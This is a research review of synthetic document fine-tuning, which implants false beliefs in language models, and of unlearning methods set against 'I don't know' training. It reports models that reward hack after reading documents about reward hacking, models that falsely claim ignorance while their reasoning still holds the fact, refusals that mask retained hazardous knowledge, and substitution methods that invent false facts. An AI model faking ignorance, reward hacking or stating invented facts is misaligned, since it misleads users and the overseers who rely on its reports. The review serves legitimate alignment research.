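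Slocum and colleagues trained adversarial probes to find any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths and also works on a new subject. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They labelled every statement by whether it was true, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested it on the one left out. The probes worked for most of the facts, but they missed all the falsehoods about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

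For the claims it catches, the probe may be detecting qualities of the text rather than secret disbelief in the model. When Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. Their invented documents also contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe could be picking up this tone, which false claims probably attract more than true ones.

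The implanted true facts guard against the crudest version of the problem because they come from the same pipeline as the false ones. Without them in its training data, the probe caught more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, probably because it could then use signs of artificial origin. Such signs are common after narrow training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong biases in the activations of narrowly fine-tuned models, and simple tools could recover the subject of the training from those biases.

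Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief without a true-or-false probe. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into associated words. They placed a claim in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. A model trained by SDF on the false claim averaged 0.006, similar to the original model's average for a true claim. This supports the view that SDF changes more than the model's replies.

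### What happens to the rest of the model's knowledge

The same SDF models averaged only 0.324 on false claims used to train other models but not them. At that score, the claims still register as false, but apparently less strongly than in the original model. Learning one falsehood may therefore make a model worse at recognizing others.

One researcher tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three of the false facts that Wang and colleagues had labelled egregious: the bad cake advice, a new dwarf planet found in 2024, and the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on location. After each training run, a probe scored 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", from 0 for false to 1 for true. The gap between the average scores for true and false statements shows how well the model separates them. The results for the 8-billion-parameter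 model were as follows.

| Training data | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cakes (40,000 documents) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet (60,000 documents) | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic varies by place (80,000 documents) | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Flight-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
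| Mathematics problems with solutions | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three falsehoods narrowed the gap, and refitting the probe after training did not restore it. The researcher concluded that false facts specifically make truth and falsehood harder to separate.

The last row is a problem for that conclusion. Ordinary mathematics narrowed the gap to 0.75, which is more than the cake documents did. The researcher suggested that mathematics differs too much from the model's usual text, but invented encyclopedia entries and news articles also differ from the flight bookings and chats that left the gap alone. The amount of training is another possible cause, since the gap shrinks in step with the number of documents. It can't be the whole explanation, because each of the control runs had 80,000 examples and two of them changed nothing. (In the smaller model the three falsehoods cut the gap from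 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79, in no such order.)

The experiment lacks a set of documents produced by the same pipeline about a true claim, such as cakes baking at 350°F. Without that control, the narrowing is good evidence that SDF can blur the distinction between true and false, but weak evidence that the claim's falsehood causes the blurring.

The same experiment also measured the effect on related beliefs. For each implanted fact, it used 20 statements that the fact makes more likely and 20 that negate them. A new dwarf planet, for instance, makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula. The table gives the average probe score before training, with the change in brackets.

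| Implanted fact | Model | The fact itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 (+0.53) | 0.48 (+0.27) | 0.40 (−0.06) |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 (+0.38) | 0.47 (−0.02) | 0.40 (−0.05) |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 (+0.05) | 0.82 (+0.05) | 0.38 (0) |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 (+0.09) | 0.68 (−0.06) | 0.29 (−0.03) |
| Arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 (+0.21) | 0.64 (+0.10) | 0.59 (−0.22) |
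| Arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 (+0.54) | 0.44 (+0.16) | 0.54 (−0.26) |

In the smaller model, the consequences of the new belief always became more believable, but statements on unrelated subjects shifted too. In the larger model, unrelated statements stayed mostly stable, but in two of three cases the consequences did not become more believable either. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs spread much more strongly in a model nine times the size, though they judged responses and this experiment measured activations.

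I would not lean on any single number here.

 

Before any training, the probe gave the smaller model a score of 0.68 for the claim that arithmetic depends on location, though nothing else suggests the model believed it. Averages over many statements are safer to rely on than a single score.

Sutradhar and Roger measured the damage in another way, by asking models whether a thing was "real or fictional" and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. They tested 24 real things, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 invented ones, such as the mineral "orrenite". In the original Qwen3-8B, the average probability of "real" was 0.946 for real things and 0.008 for invented ones, a separation of 0.938. Across 25 models, each trained by SDF on one false fact, the separation fell to 0.620. The probability of "real" stayed high for real things, at 0.963, but rose to 0.343 for invented ones. Famous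 fictions such as Hogwarts were much less affected, with a separation of 0.925.

So these models had become more likely to treat unfamiliar claims as true, without becoming less likely to accept familiar facts. The 3-billion-parameter Llama changed in a similar direction, with higher scores for false statements, whereas in the 8-billion-parameter model the scores for true statements fell. Sutradhar and Roger had no control trained on true documents either. Training on thousands of confident texts about an obscure but real mineral might well make a model just as likely to accept unfamiliar claims.

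Some evidence suggests that true documents can have side effects of this kind. *To What Extent Is Qwen3-32B Predicting Its Persona?* reports that after SDF on a new fact, the model answered questions about other, untrained facts more confidently but no more accurately. In another experiment from the same paper, training on documents about real events of 2025 reduced how often the model declined to answer because of its knowledge cutoff, from 36–56% of the time, depending on the system prompt, to 0–17%. Those questions were about events the documents covered, so the drop was mostly an intended effect of the training. The extra confidence about untrained facts is a harmful side effect, and it matters for refusal because an overconfident model may be less likely to say "I don't know".

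### The model's belief or the assistant's

The persona account holds that a language model simulates an assistant. If so, a model trained on a false claim might itself treat the claim as true, or it might only predict that the assistant believes it. Ordinary SDF documents can't distinguish these possibilities because they describe the world without mentioning the assistant.

The Qwen3-32B experiment tests whether a model that repeats a trained falsehood is simply predicting what its character would say. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. One set described a harmless mistake about lipoic acid, a compound involved in metabolism. The researchers then asked the model about the claim under different system prompts. If the model were simply predicting its character, it should make the mistake when the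 prompt names it Qwen and avoid it when the prompt names it Claude.

Under every prompt, the model learned that Qwen holds the false belief, and to some extent it adopted the belief itself. It stated the belief as its own more often when the prompt called it Qwen, and most often when the prompt told it to play the part of Qwen. It was much less likely to adopt a belief that could hurt a user, such as a false claim about when the toxic compound nickel carbonyl forms. The model did not adopt the belief when the documents were only put in the prompt, with no training.

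The researchers consider this a negative result overall because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They also note that the model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as Qwen would, in which case it is complying rather than revealing what it believes. The model may have been reluctant about harmful claims because the assistant's values limit what it will act out, or only because those claims were less believable.

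The evidence favours the view that ordinary SDF changes the model's world model. The implanted claims affect how the model handles code, budgets and physics problems without any mention of the assistant, and they persist when the model is told to set its training aside. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-play and sensitivity to context remain possible explanations after SDF, as they are for beliefs that nobody implanted.

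Documents about the assistant can also change its behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) but include no examples of it. The models then reward hacked more or less often, depending on the texts' content.

Facts about the world seem to have less influence on behaviour. *Understanding LLM Generalization through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis with training on conversations that express liberal or conservative views. The documents changed the model's sentiment on questions directly about their subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in other tasks. The effects of the conversations weakened with distance from politics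 but still carried over to a task that measures gender bias.

This is compatible with the smart oven and bakery budget results because those tasks need the implanted fact as an input. An oven program has to contain a temperature, whereas a belief about factory farming affects most tasks only if the model also gives weight to the issue. The comparison between documents and conversations is confounded because the two differ in subject as well as form. If the result holds up, it suggests that a falsehood the assistant learns to state itself may change its behavior more than the same falsehood read in an encyclopedia.

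### The objection that deception damages trust

Wang and colleagues raised an ethical concern about their method. If models come to expect that people routinely alter models' beliefs, they may stop believing what people, including their developers, tell them. Wang and colleagues also noted that current models, when asked, often express discomfort about learning false information.

A critic made this objection more strongly after publication. The critic argued that models inevitably encounter lies in web text and users' messages, but that fine-tuning is one of the few ways developers can communicate with a model directly, and using it to plant falsehoods damages that channel. The critic expected models to become more suspicious and the implanted beliefs to be shallow, like propaganda that people repeat in the right company without accepting it.

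One of the researchers who developed the method replied that the concern applies to widely deployed models and much less to research, and that disclosure removes most of the harm. Developers can tell a model that its training included some falsehoods without saying which. A virology professor might tell students the same about the course on the first day of class, to hinder any who planned to build a weapon. Few students would feel betrayed or distrust the professor on other subjects. Wang and colleagues recommend that any developer who uses SDF on a broadly deployed system tell the model and announce it publicly.

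The critic was not reassured, because the model also learns from disclosure that its most trusted source sometimes lies. Research and deployment are also hard to keep separate. A deployed model may suspect that it is in a laboratory test, and then apply whatever it has learned about how researchers treat test models to its real users. The author accepted that this was uncertain.

The experiments mostly suggest that implanted beliefs are not shallow, at least for plausible claims. SDF models kept believing the claims even when told that their training contained a falsehood, which is close to disclosure. But a more capable model might recognize the falsehood. *Alignment Pretraining Could Backfire* argues that language models are good at inferring where a text came from and should be able to spot documents that nothing else in their training data refers to. Adversarial probes can detect traces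 of most implanted falsehoods, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might use these traces.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test, which is to fine-tune a model to tell its implanted beliefs from its real ones and see whether it can. That would show how well the deception holds up. These experiments did not measure whether models that learn of the practice become less willing to believe their developers.

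## Making a model forget: wrong answers against "I don't know"

Unlearning is meant to leave a model with no belief on some subject, whereas training on synthetic documents gives it a new one. Developers want this when a person asks them to delete private details, a publisher objects to the use of copyrighted text, or the knowledge is dangerous. Retraining the model from scratch without the material would be ideal but costs too much, so unlearning methods are meant to approximate the result through fine-tuning.

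After unlearning, a model asked for Wilhelm Wattenbach's birthplace may give a wrong answer or "I don't know", depending on the method. Unlearning research therefore comes closest to a direct comparison of trained falsehood with refusal.

### Forget loss and retain loss

Most methods minimize a sum of two terms, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\left[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

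D_F is the forget set, the material to remove, and D_R is the retain set, a sample of what the model should keep. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the original model's. The weight λ sets the balance between the forget and retain losses. The main families of methods differ in the forget loss.

| Family | What the forget loss rewards | Typical reply about a forgotten fact |
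|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and NPO | A low probability for the true answer | Repeated or irrelevant tokens |
| Scrambled features (RMU) | Activations that match a random vector | A fluent invention |
| Substitution (WHP and WHP+) | The prediction that would suit someone else | A false fact |
| "I don't know" training | A refusal | A refusal, which the model may withdraw |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the true answer. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) explain in *Who's Harry Potter?* why this works badly on novels. In the passage "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict what follows "my name is". Lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry Potter's best friend takes many steps, and then "Hermione" becomes the most likely answer. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the true answer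 approaches zero, so the training has no natural stopping point.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a fix. Preference optimization normally trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected response, here the true answer, and compares its probability with that under a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

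Differentiating this gives the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks toward zero as the true answer becomes less likely, weakening the updates. Gu and colleagues argue that NPO's loss still grows without limit, but this doesn't fit the formula, in which the loss falls to zero as r does. Their measurements are more convincing. After NPO, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model answered 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591.

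RMU leaves the output alone and scrambles the model's internal features. For each token t of a forget text x with L(x) tokens, it pushes the activation M at a chosen layer toward a fixed random vector u, scaled by a constant c:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\left\lVert M_\theta(t;x) - c\,u\right\rVert^2\right]$$

This preserves general knowledge well (1,597 correct answers on the same questions), but the model seldom answers "I don't know". Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its cardiovascular risks. The model unlearned with RMU invented a description of the drug, and the one unlearned with NPO repeated abnormal tokens.

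"I don't know" training is the simplest of the four. It pairs each question in the forget set with a refusal from a list of templates and applies the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

### Substituting someone else's facts

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict at each point in their text. They estimated this in two ways. First, they trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, so that it leaned even more heavily toward them. Any token whose score rose in this "reinforced" copy was probably specific to the books. Second, they had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 of the books' distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch, and ran the original model on the translated text. The two combine as

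$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where v holds the scores for every possible next token, v_base comes from the translated text, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The top-scoring token becomes the training target, while the input remains the original text.

About an hour of computing on one GPU cut the model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books from 0.290 to 0.007, and no standard benchmark score fell by more than 2.6 points. But the model gave wrong answers about Harry Potter instead of saying that it had never heard of him. It called him "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed a "Hogwarts School for Magic" from an invented series called "Harry Hex".

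The released model also gave false answers about facts outside the stories. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), a survey, reports that the model denied that J.K. Rowling wrote the series and credited one of the books to a Chris Moriarty. When asked who wrote the series, the model replied that no such series existed. These answers contradict one another, so the training evidently did not give the model a coherent alternative history, as training on invented documents can.

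Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, turned the method into one that removes a single person. It should make a model forget Wattenbach while it still knows that Rantzau is in Holstein, even if both facts appear in the same article. They treat what the model knows about him, E, as a hidden cause that links the question to the answer. His real biography is one possible value of E, and anyone else's biography is another. The target averages the predictions over many of them:

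$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x, E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

To approximate each term, they replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in the text with another person's name, prompt the model to use its knowledge of that person, record its predictions, and change the name back in them. They repeat this with several people, average the predictions, and train the model to match the average. Later work calls the method WHP+.

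Liu and colleagues include "not fabricating facts" among their criteria for success, and report that averaging over several stand-ins reduces fabrication. Averaging works by making the target less confident. If twenty stand-ins were born in twenty different towns, the target gives each town a probability of about 5%, but a model that names one of them will still be wrong.

### Obfuscation against removal

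Sun and colleagues call substitution "obfuscation" because it adds distracting facts without removing the true one. They propose that a model has forgotten a fact when it is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained without that fact. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, in nats.

Suppose a question offers four towns. A model with no information divides its probability evenly, for an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A model after substitution might give Berlin 0.5, Rantzau 0.4 and the other two towns 0.05 each, for an entropy of 1.01 nats. It would answer "Berlin" and appear to have forgotten Rantzau. But if the next question leaves Berlin out, Rantzau has 0.4 of the remaining 0.5, or 80%.

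Entropy can't identify surviving knowledge by itself, however. A model that gave Berlin 0.97 and every other town 0.01 would have an entropy of only 0.17, although Rantzau would be no more likely than the rest. Sun and colleagues therefore combine entropy with accuracy on three kinds of question:

- Open questions, such as where Wattenbach was born.
- Yes-or-no questions, which propose either the true town, a false one from the substitution training, or a false one that never appeared in it.
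- Multiple-choice questions with five options, including the true answer and one false answer from training.

Their own method, DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions), trains directly for even odds. They sample 20 passages about a person from the model, turn them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[P_\theta(c\mid X_i)\,\Vert\,\hat{P}(c\mid X_i)\right] + \sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[P_\theta(c\mid X_j)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta_{\text{orig}}}(c\mid X_j)\right]$$

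Here c is the letter of an option and P̂ gives each letter the same probability. The first sum covers the questions about the person. The second covers questions about 100 celebrities, which the model should answer as it did before. Training doesn't require the right answers, because the aim is to flatten whatever the model predicts.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five pairs of people to forget. Overlap is the percentage of the true answer's wording that appears in the model's reply. "Same-article facts" are facts the model should keep, taken from the forgotten people's Wikipedia pages.

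| Measure | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people: refusals on open questions (%) | 0.00 | 9.23 | 92.72 |
| Forgotten people: overlap on open questions | 53.04 | 21.01 | 10.70 |
| Forgotten people: multiple-choice accuracy (chance is 20%) | 74.26 | 36.73 | 18.86 |
| Forgotten people: multiple-choice entropy (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Other people: overlap on open questions | 91.17 | 90.12 | 90.34 |
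| Same-article facts: overlap on open questions | 59.62 | 55.65 | 60.53 |
| Same-article facts: yes-or-no accuracy | 45.00 | 24.30 | 37.34 |
| Same-article facts: multiple-choice accuracy | 76.73 | 73.08 | 63.19 |

No training target in DF-MCQ contains a refusal. The model learned only to spread its bets over letters, yet it answered open questions with sentences such as "I couldn't find any information on a person named Wilhelm Wattenbach". Sun and colleagues explain this as the existing habit of a well-trained assistant when it lacks an answer. They also adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the 92.72% is partly a product of selection. (The wording is slightly untrue as well, since the model had not searched for anything.)

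WHP+ gave mostly false answers. Its false answers included that Benedetto Varchi, another of the people to forget, was born in New York City, and that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany. The errors also spread to places. The WHP+ model located the German village of Rantzau in New York State, although nobody had tried to change anything about Rantzau and WHP+ was designed to protect this kind of fact. The DF-MCQ model correctly located the village in Schleswig-Holstein. Sun and colleagues trace the WHP+ error to a substitution sample in which the United States replaced Germany.

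The example makes the importance of such errors look clearer than it is. With WHP+, overlap on open questions fell by about four points for same-article facts and one point for other people. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about same-article facts nearly halved. DF-MCQ did better on both kinds of question, but it lost 13.5 points on multiple-choice questions about the same facts, compared with 3.7 for WHP+. Sun and colleagues call this a slight side effect of training only on multiple-choice questions. It is the largest loss of retained knowledge in that format, and it was not caused by training on falsehoods.

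The two methods also differ in more than whether they train on false answers. WHP+, as Liu and colleagues designed it, uses no retain data, whereas DF-MCQ has a retain loss, and the two train on different kinds of text. Some of DF-MCQ's advantage on retained facts may therefore come from its retain loss rather than from avoiding false answers.

Another problem with substitution was that the WHP+ model answered yes to every yes-or-no question about a forgotten person, whether the correct answer was yes or no. The more effectively the training hid the true answers to open questions, the more often the model said yes (a correlation of 0.84). Answers that are always yes can't show what the model still knows, so the multiple-choice scores are better evidence. Those scores varied widely between people. After the supposed forgetting, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, below chance, for one pair and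 rose from 49% to 72% for another.

DF-MCQ seems to have removed more knowledge, though perhaps not all of it. When the prompt forced a choice, the model answered yes to 78% of true proposals, compared with 58% and 66% of false ones in the two original sets, and 75% and 69% in two sets built from DF-MCQ's training questions. With only 23 true proposals, these gaps are too small to show that knowledge survived.

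Training on falsehoods at a much larger scale has also done little to suppress knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Adding falsified documents on the subject gave no compelling gain over filtering alone, and often raised scores on the test of the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit cues in a multiple-choice test, and that the documents did not instil a coherent false belief because they were falsified one by one, without the shared world that synthetic document fine-tuning uses.

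### Refusals that leave the knowledge in place

Gu and colleagues define honest unlearning by two conditions. The model must remain as useful and honest as before on the retain set. On the forget set, it must really have lost the knowledge and must consistently acknowledge this. A reply is dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a replacement, or states uncertainty and then abandons it when the user rephrases the question or presses gently.

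Nine methods were tested on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and none met the definition. Five came from the gradient-ascent family, three from the scrambled-feature family, and one, IDK+AP, from "I don't know" training.

IDK+AP produced what Gu and colleagues call masked knowledge. In a second model, with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the hazardous questions barely changed, from 71.09% to 70.70%, but refusals of the same questions in open-ended form rose from 5.92% to 15.01%. The model was therefore refusing some questions on a subject it still knew about.

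Gu and colleagues test whether refusals last by asking again. Their two-round measure multiplies the share of questions the model refuses at first by the share of those refusals that survive the follow-up. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and still refuses 30 of them when asked again, it scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. By this measure, IDK+AP did not improve the second model. Only 35% of its refusals survived, giving a score of 5.3%. The untrained model refused less often, but a larger share of its refusals survived, and it scored 5.6%.

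These results are good evidence that a model can refuse to answer without having forgotten the answer. They don't establish whether the refusals were lies. The training targets that Gu and colleagues quote are refusals to discuss a topic rather than claims of ignorance, such as "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism." A model that keeps the knowledge and gives this reply has said nothing false about what it knows. Their automatic detector counts both claims of ignorance and refusals to discuss a topic as refusals.

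The follow-up question makes the confusion worse. The model is asked whether it is "really sure" it doesn't know the answer, and must reply yes or no. "Yes" counts as consistent and "no" as a failure. This measure suits statements of ignorance, but a model that had declined on policy grounds and then truthfully admitted that it knew the answer would fail.

A clearer case of false ignorance comes from reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter model facts about 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget 1% of them. They compared three ways of training on "I don't know" and scored how completely each removed the facts from the answer and from the reasoning, where 1 means complete forgetting.

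| What the model trains on | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" as the answer, with the reasoning left out of the loss | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| "I don't know" in place of both | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning that drifts into confusion, then "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In the first version, the model's reasoning still contained the fact almost intact, and the model then replied that it did not know. This is unsurprising because the loss was not applied to the reasoning, but it makes the falsehood visible. The third version had the best average. Its training targets are passages expressing confusion, which GPT-4o wrote on request. If the model still has the knowledge, it has learned to fake its reasoning as well as its answer. Yoon and colleagues did not test whether this affects honesty elsewhere.

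The researchers also found that forgetting depended on how the model generated its reply. Training the model to say "I don't know" in place of both its reasoning and its answer seemed to work completely by the fourth pass through the data. But when they forced the model to skip its reasoning, it still produced much of the content it was meant to forget.

Gu and colleagues nonetheless regard substitution as worse than refusal, because an invented fact misleads a user more than stated uncertainty does. They did not test any substitution method, but their argument about users seems right even when the refusal is false. A user who is told "Berlin" comes away with a false belief about Wattenbach and no reason to check it. A false "I don't know" misleads the user only about what the model knows, and the user can still look for the answer elsewhere.

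The ranking is less obvious for the model's own honesty. A false "I don't know" always contradicts something the model still represents, whereas a substituted answer does so only if the model still represents the true one. With WHP+, the model apparently kept the true answers about some people but not others.

### Making the refusal true

One remedy is to remove the knowledge first and then teach the refusal. Gu and colleagues ran "I don't know" training on a model that RMU had already scrambled. The model then refused 63.41% of the hazardous questions, but only 26.17% over two rounds. Its refusals were more or less true, yet it gave most of them up when asked again, so losing knowledge evidently does not make a model keep saying that it doesn't know.

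Their alternative, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), also starts from the scrambled model. They give it 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as the number of neurons in one named man's brain, and tell it to admit when it doesn't know. They then average its activations just before it replies. This average, called the refusal vector, replaces the random vector u in RMU's loss. Further training pushes the model's activations on texts it is meant to forget toward the refusal vector.

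The model then refused 60.86% of the questions at first and 45.42% over two rounds. Its accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions was 30.56%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When ReVa was applied after BLUR, a variant of RMU, the model refused 64.31% at first and 63.00% over two rounds, so it kept almost all its refusals. But in a longer test of ReVa, refusals fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth.

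The scrambling was essential. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to a model that still had the knowledge, accuracy stayed at about 65% and refusals at about 2%. The admissions of ignorance that ReVa produced also did not carry over to a multiple-choice format with "I don't know" as a fifth option, which the model chose only 7% of the time.

Other models often chose that option regardless of its wording. After NPO, the 8-billion-parameter model chose "I don't know" in 71.01% of cases, and 71.12% when Gu and colleagues replaced those words with "I like the weather in California". In Zephyr, moving the option to a random position lowered the rate to about one in five, the rate expected from guessing. The NPO models had apparently learned to avoid the first four answer letters.

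DF-MCQ produces refusals without a separate refusal step, but ME+GD, an existing method based on a similar idea, worked much less well when Gu and colleagues tested it. ME+GD raises the entropy of predictions over the whole vocabulary, not just over the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. After this training, Zephyr refused only 3.58% of the time. Sun and colleagues had predicted that flattening would fail over so many possible outputs. The starting model may matter as much, because Zephyr rarely refused anything before training.

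*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) links the two steps through an "energy" index that measures whether the model has the relevant knowledge. It trains the model so that forgotten material crosses a boundary on this index, then uses the same index to trigger refusals when the model is in use. In principle, this makes a refusal depend on whether the model lacks the knowledge. How often the refusals are true depends on how well the index tracks what the model knows.

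### Honesty about everything else

Gu and colleagues also measured whether unlearning harmed honesty on material the model was supposed to keep, using two percentage scores. The first, the agreement rate, is how often the model calls its own answer to a common-sense question reasonable when shown it afterward. The second, for robustness, uses worked examples in which the correct answer is always option A. The more these examples lower the model's accuracy on other questions, the lower the score.

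| Model and training | Agreement | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, before unlearning | 87.88 | 53.37 |
| Zephyr, scrambled features: RMU | 89.63 | 51.60 |
| Zephyr, scrambled features: BLUR | 89.02 | 56.59 |
| Zephyr, scrambled features: ME+GD | 91.46 | 46.80 |
| Zephyr, RMU then "I don't know" training | 83.00 | 67.47 |
| Zephyr, RMU then ReVa | 91.00 | 71.37 |
| 8B model, before unlearning | 86.20 | not given |
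| 8B model, "I don't know" training: IDK+AP | 95.20 | not given |
| 8B model, gradient ascent: GradDiff | 83.60 | not given |
| 8B model, gradient ascent: NPO | 6.40 | not given |
| 8B model, gradient ascent: SimNPO | 0.60 | not given |

On these scores, training to refuse did no consistent harm, and ReVa was associated with an improvement. Gradient ascent scored badly, but mainly because it broke the models. The model trained with SimNPO followed instructions in fewer than 1% of cases, so it could hardly have said yes when asked to. "I don't know" training had one severe side effect, in Zephyr only, where IDK+AP reduced instruction-following from 99% to 26.6%.

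Neither score measures honesty in the sense of whether a model says what it believes. A model that approved every answer it gave would score 100% for agreement, even if all the answers were wrong. The robustness score is closer to a test of suggestibility. The table also can't show whether invented facts would have done more harm, because it includes no substitution method.

A more direct test of truthfulness suggests that the way a model is made to forget can affect its answers on unrelated subjects. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a method close to RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. They varied only the direction in which they pushed the activations of the forget texts. One version used a random direction, and the other used a truth direction taken from a probe trained on true and false answers. They then tested the models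 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

Both directions brought Zephyr's accuracy on the hazardous questions down from 54.4% to near chance (25.6% with the random direction and 28.2% with the truth direction). On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the random direction changed the score by an average of 0.1 points, while the truth direction raised it by 6.6. Removing the truth direction from the forget texts' activations lowered the score by 14.0 points. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with adding the truth direction raising the score by 6.6 points and removing it lowering the score by 4.7.

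None of the training targets in this experiment was a false statement, so a model can become less truthful in general without being trained on falsehoods. Dang and colleagues built the truth direction from half of TruthfulQA's own questions, which probably inflates the gains. Removing the direction also lowered Zephyr's score on the general exam MMLU by 6.4 points, so part of the loss of truthfulness may come from general damage to the model.

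## Questions beyond the model's knowledge: training it to guess or to abstain

Unlearning can teach a model to claim ignorance of something it knows. When a model never had the answer, "I don't know" is true, and so is the usual alternative, a correct answer that the trainers take from a reference source. Suppose a model has never learned where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, and its training data pair the question with "Rantzau". The model might memorize the fact. It might also learn to answer any question about an obscure historian's birthplace with a plausible German town. Training data that contain no false statements can therefore teach a model to guess.

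### The default answer

To find out which lesson models learn, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the training loss. A model struggles to fit the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can still lower its loss by giving all of them the single distribution of responses that suits them best on average:

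$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and sᵢ is the training signal for question xᵢ, either a target answer or a reward. The result doesn't depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call it a "blind guess". They predicted that a model would default to it on any new question it could not answer.

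They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the TriviaQA question set. To score how unfamiliar each question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three versions that differed only in the target answers.

| Target answers in training | Response to new unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
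| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | Mostly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" targets as in the second version, placed without regard to familiarity | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not depend on familiarity |

The third version is a control that most refusal experiments lack. Its training data contained as many refusals as the second version's, yet only the second learned to abstain selectively. The number of refusals therefore can't explain the difference. The refusals had to be paired with questions the model couldn't answer.

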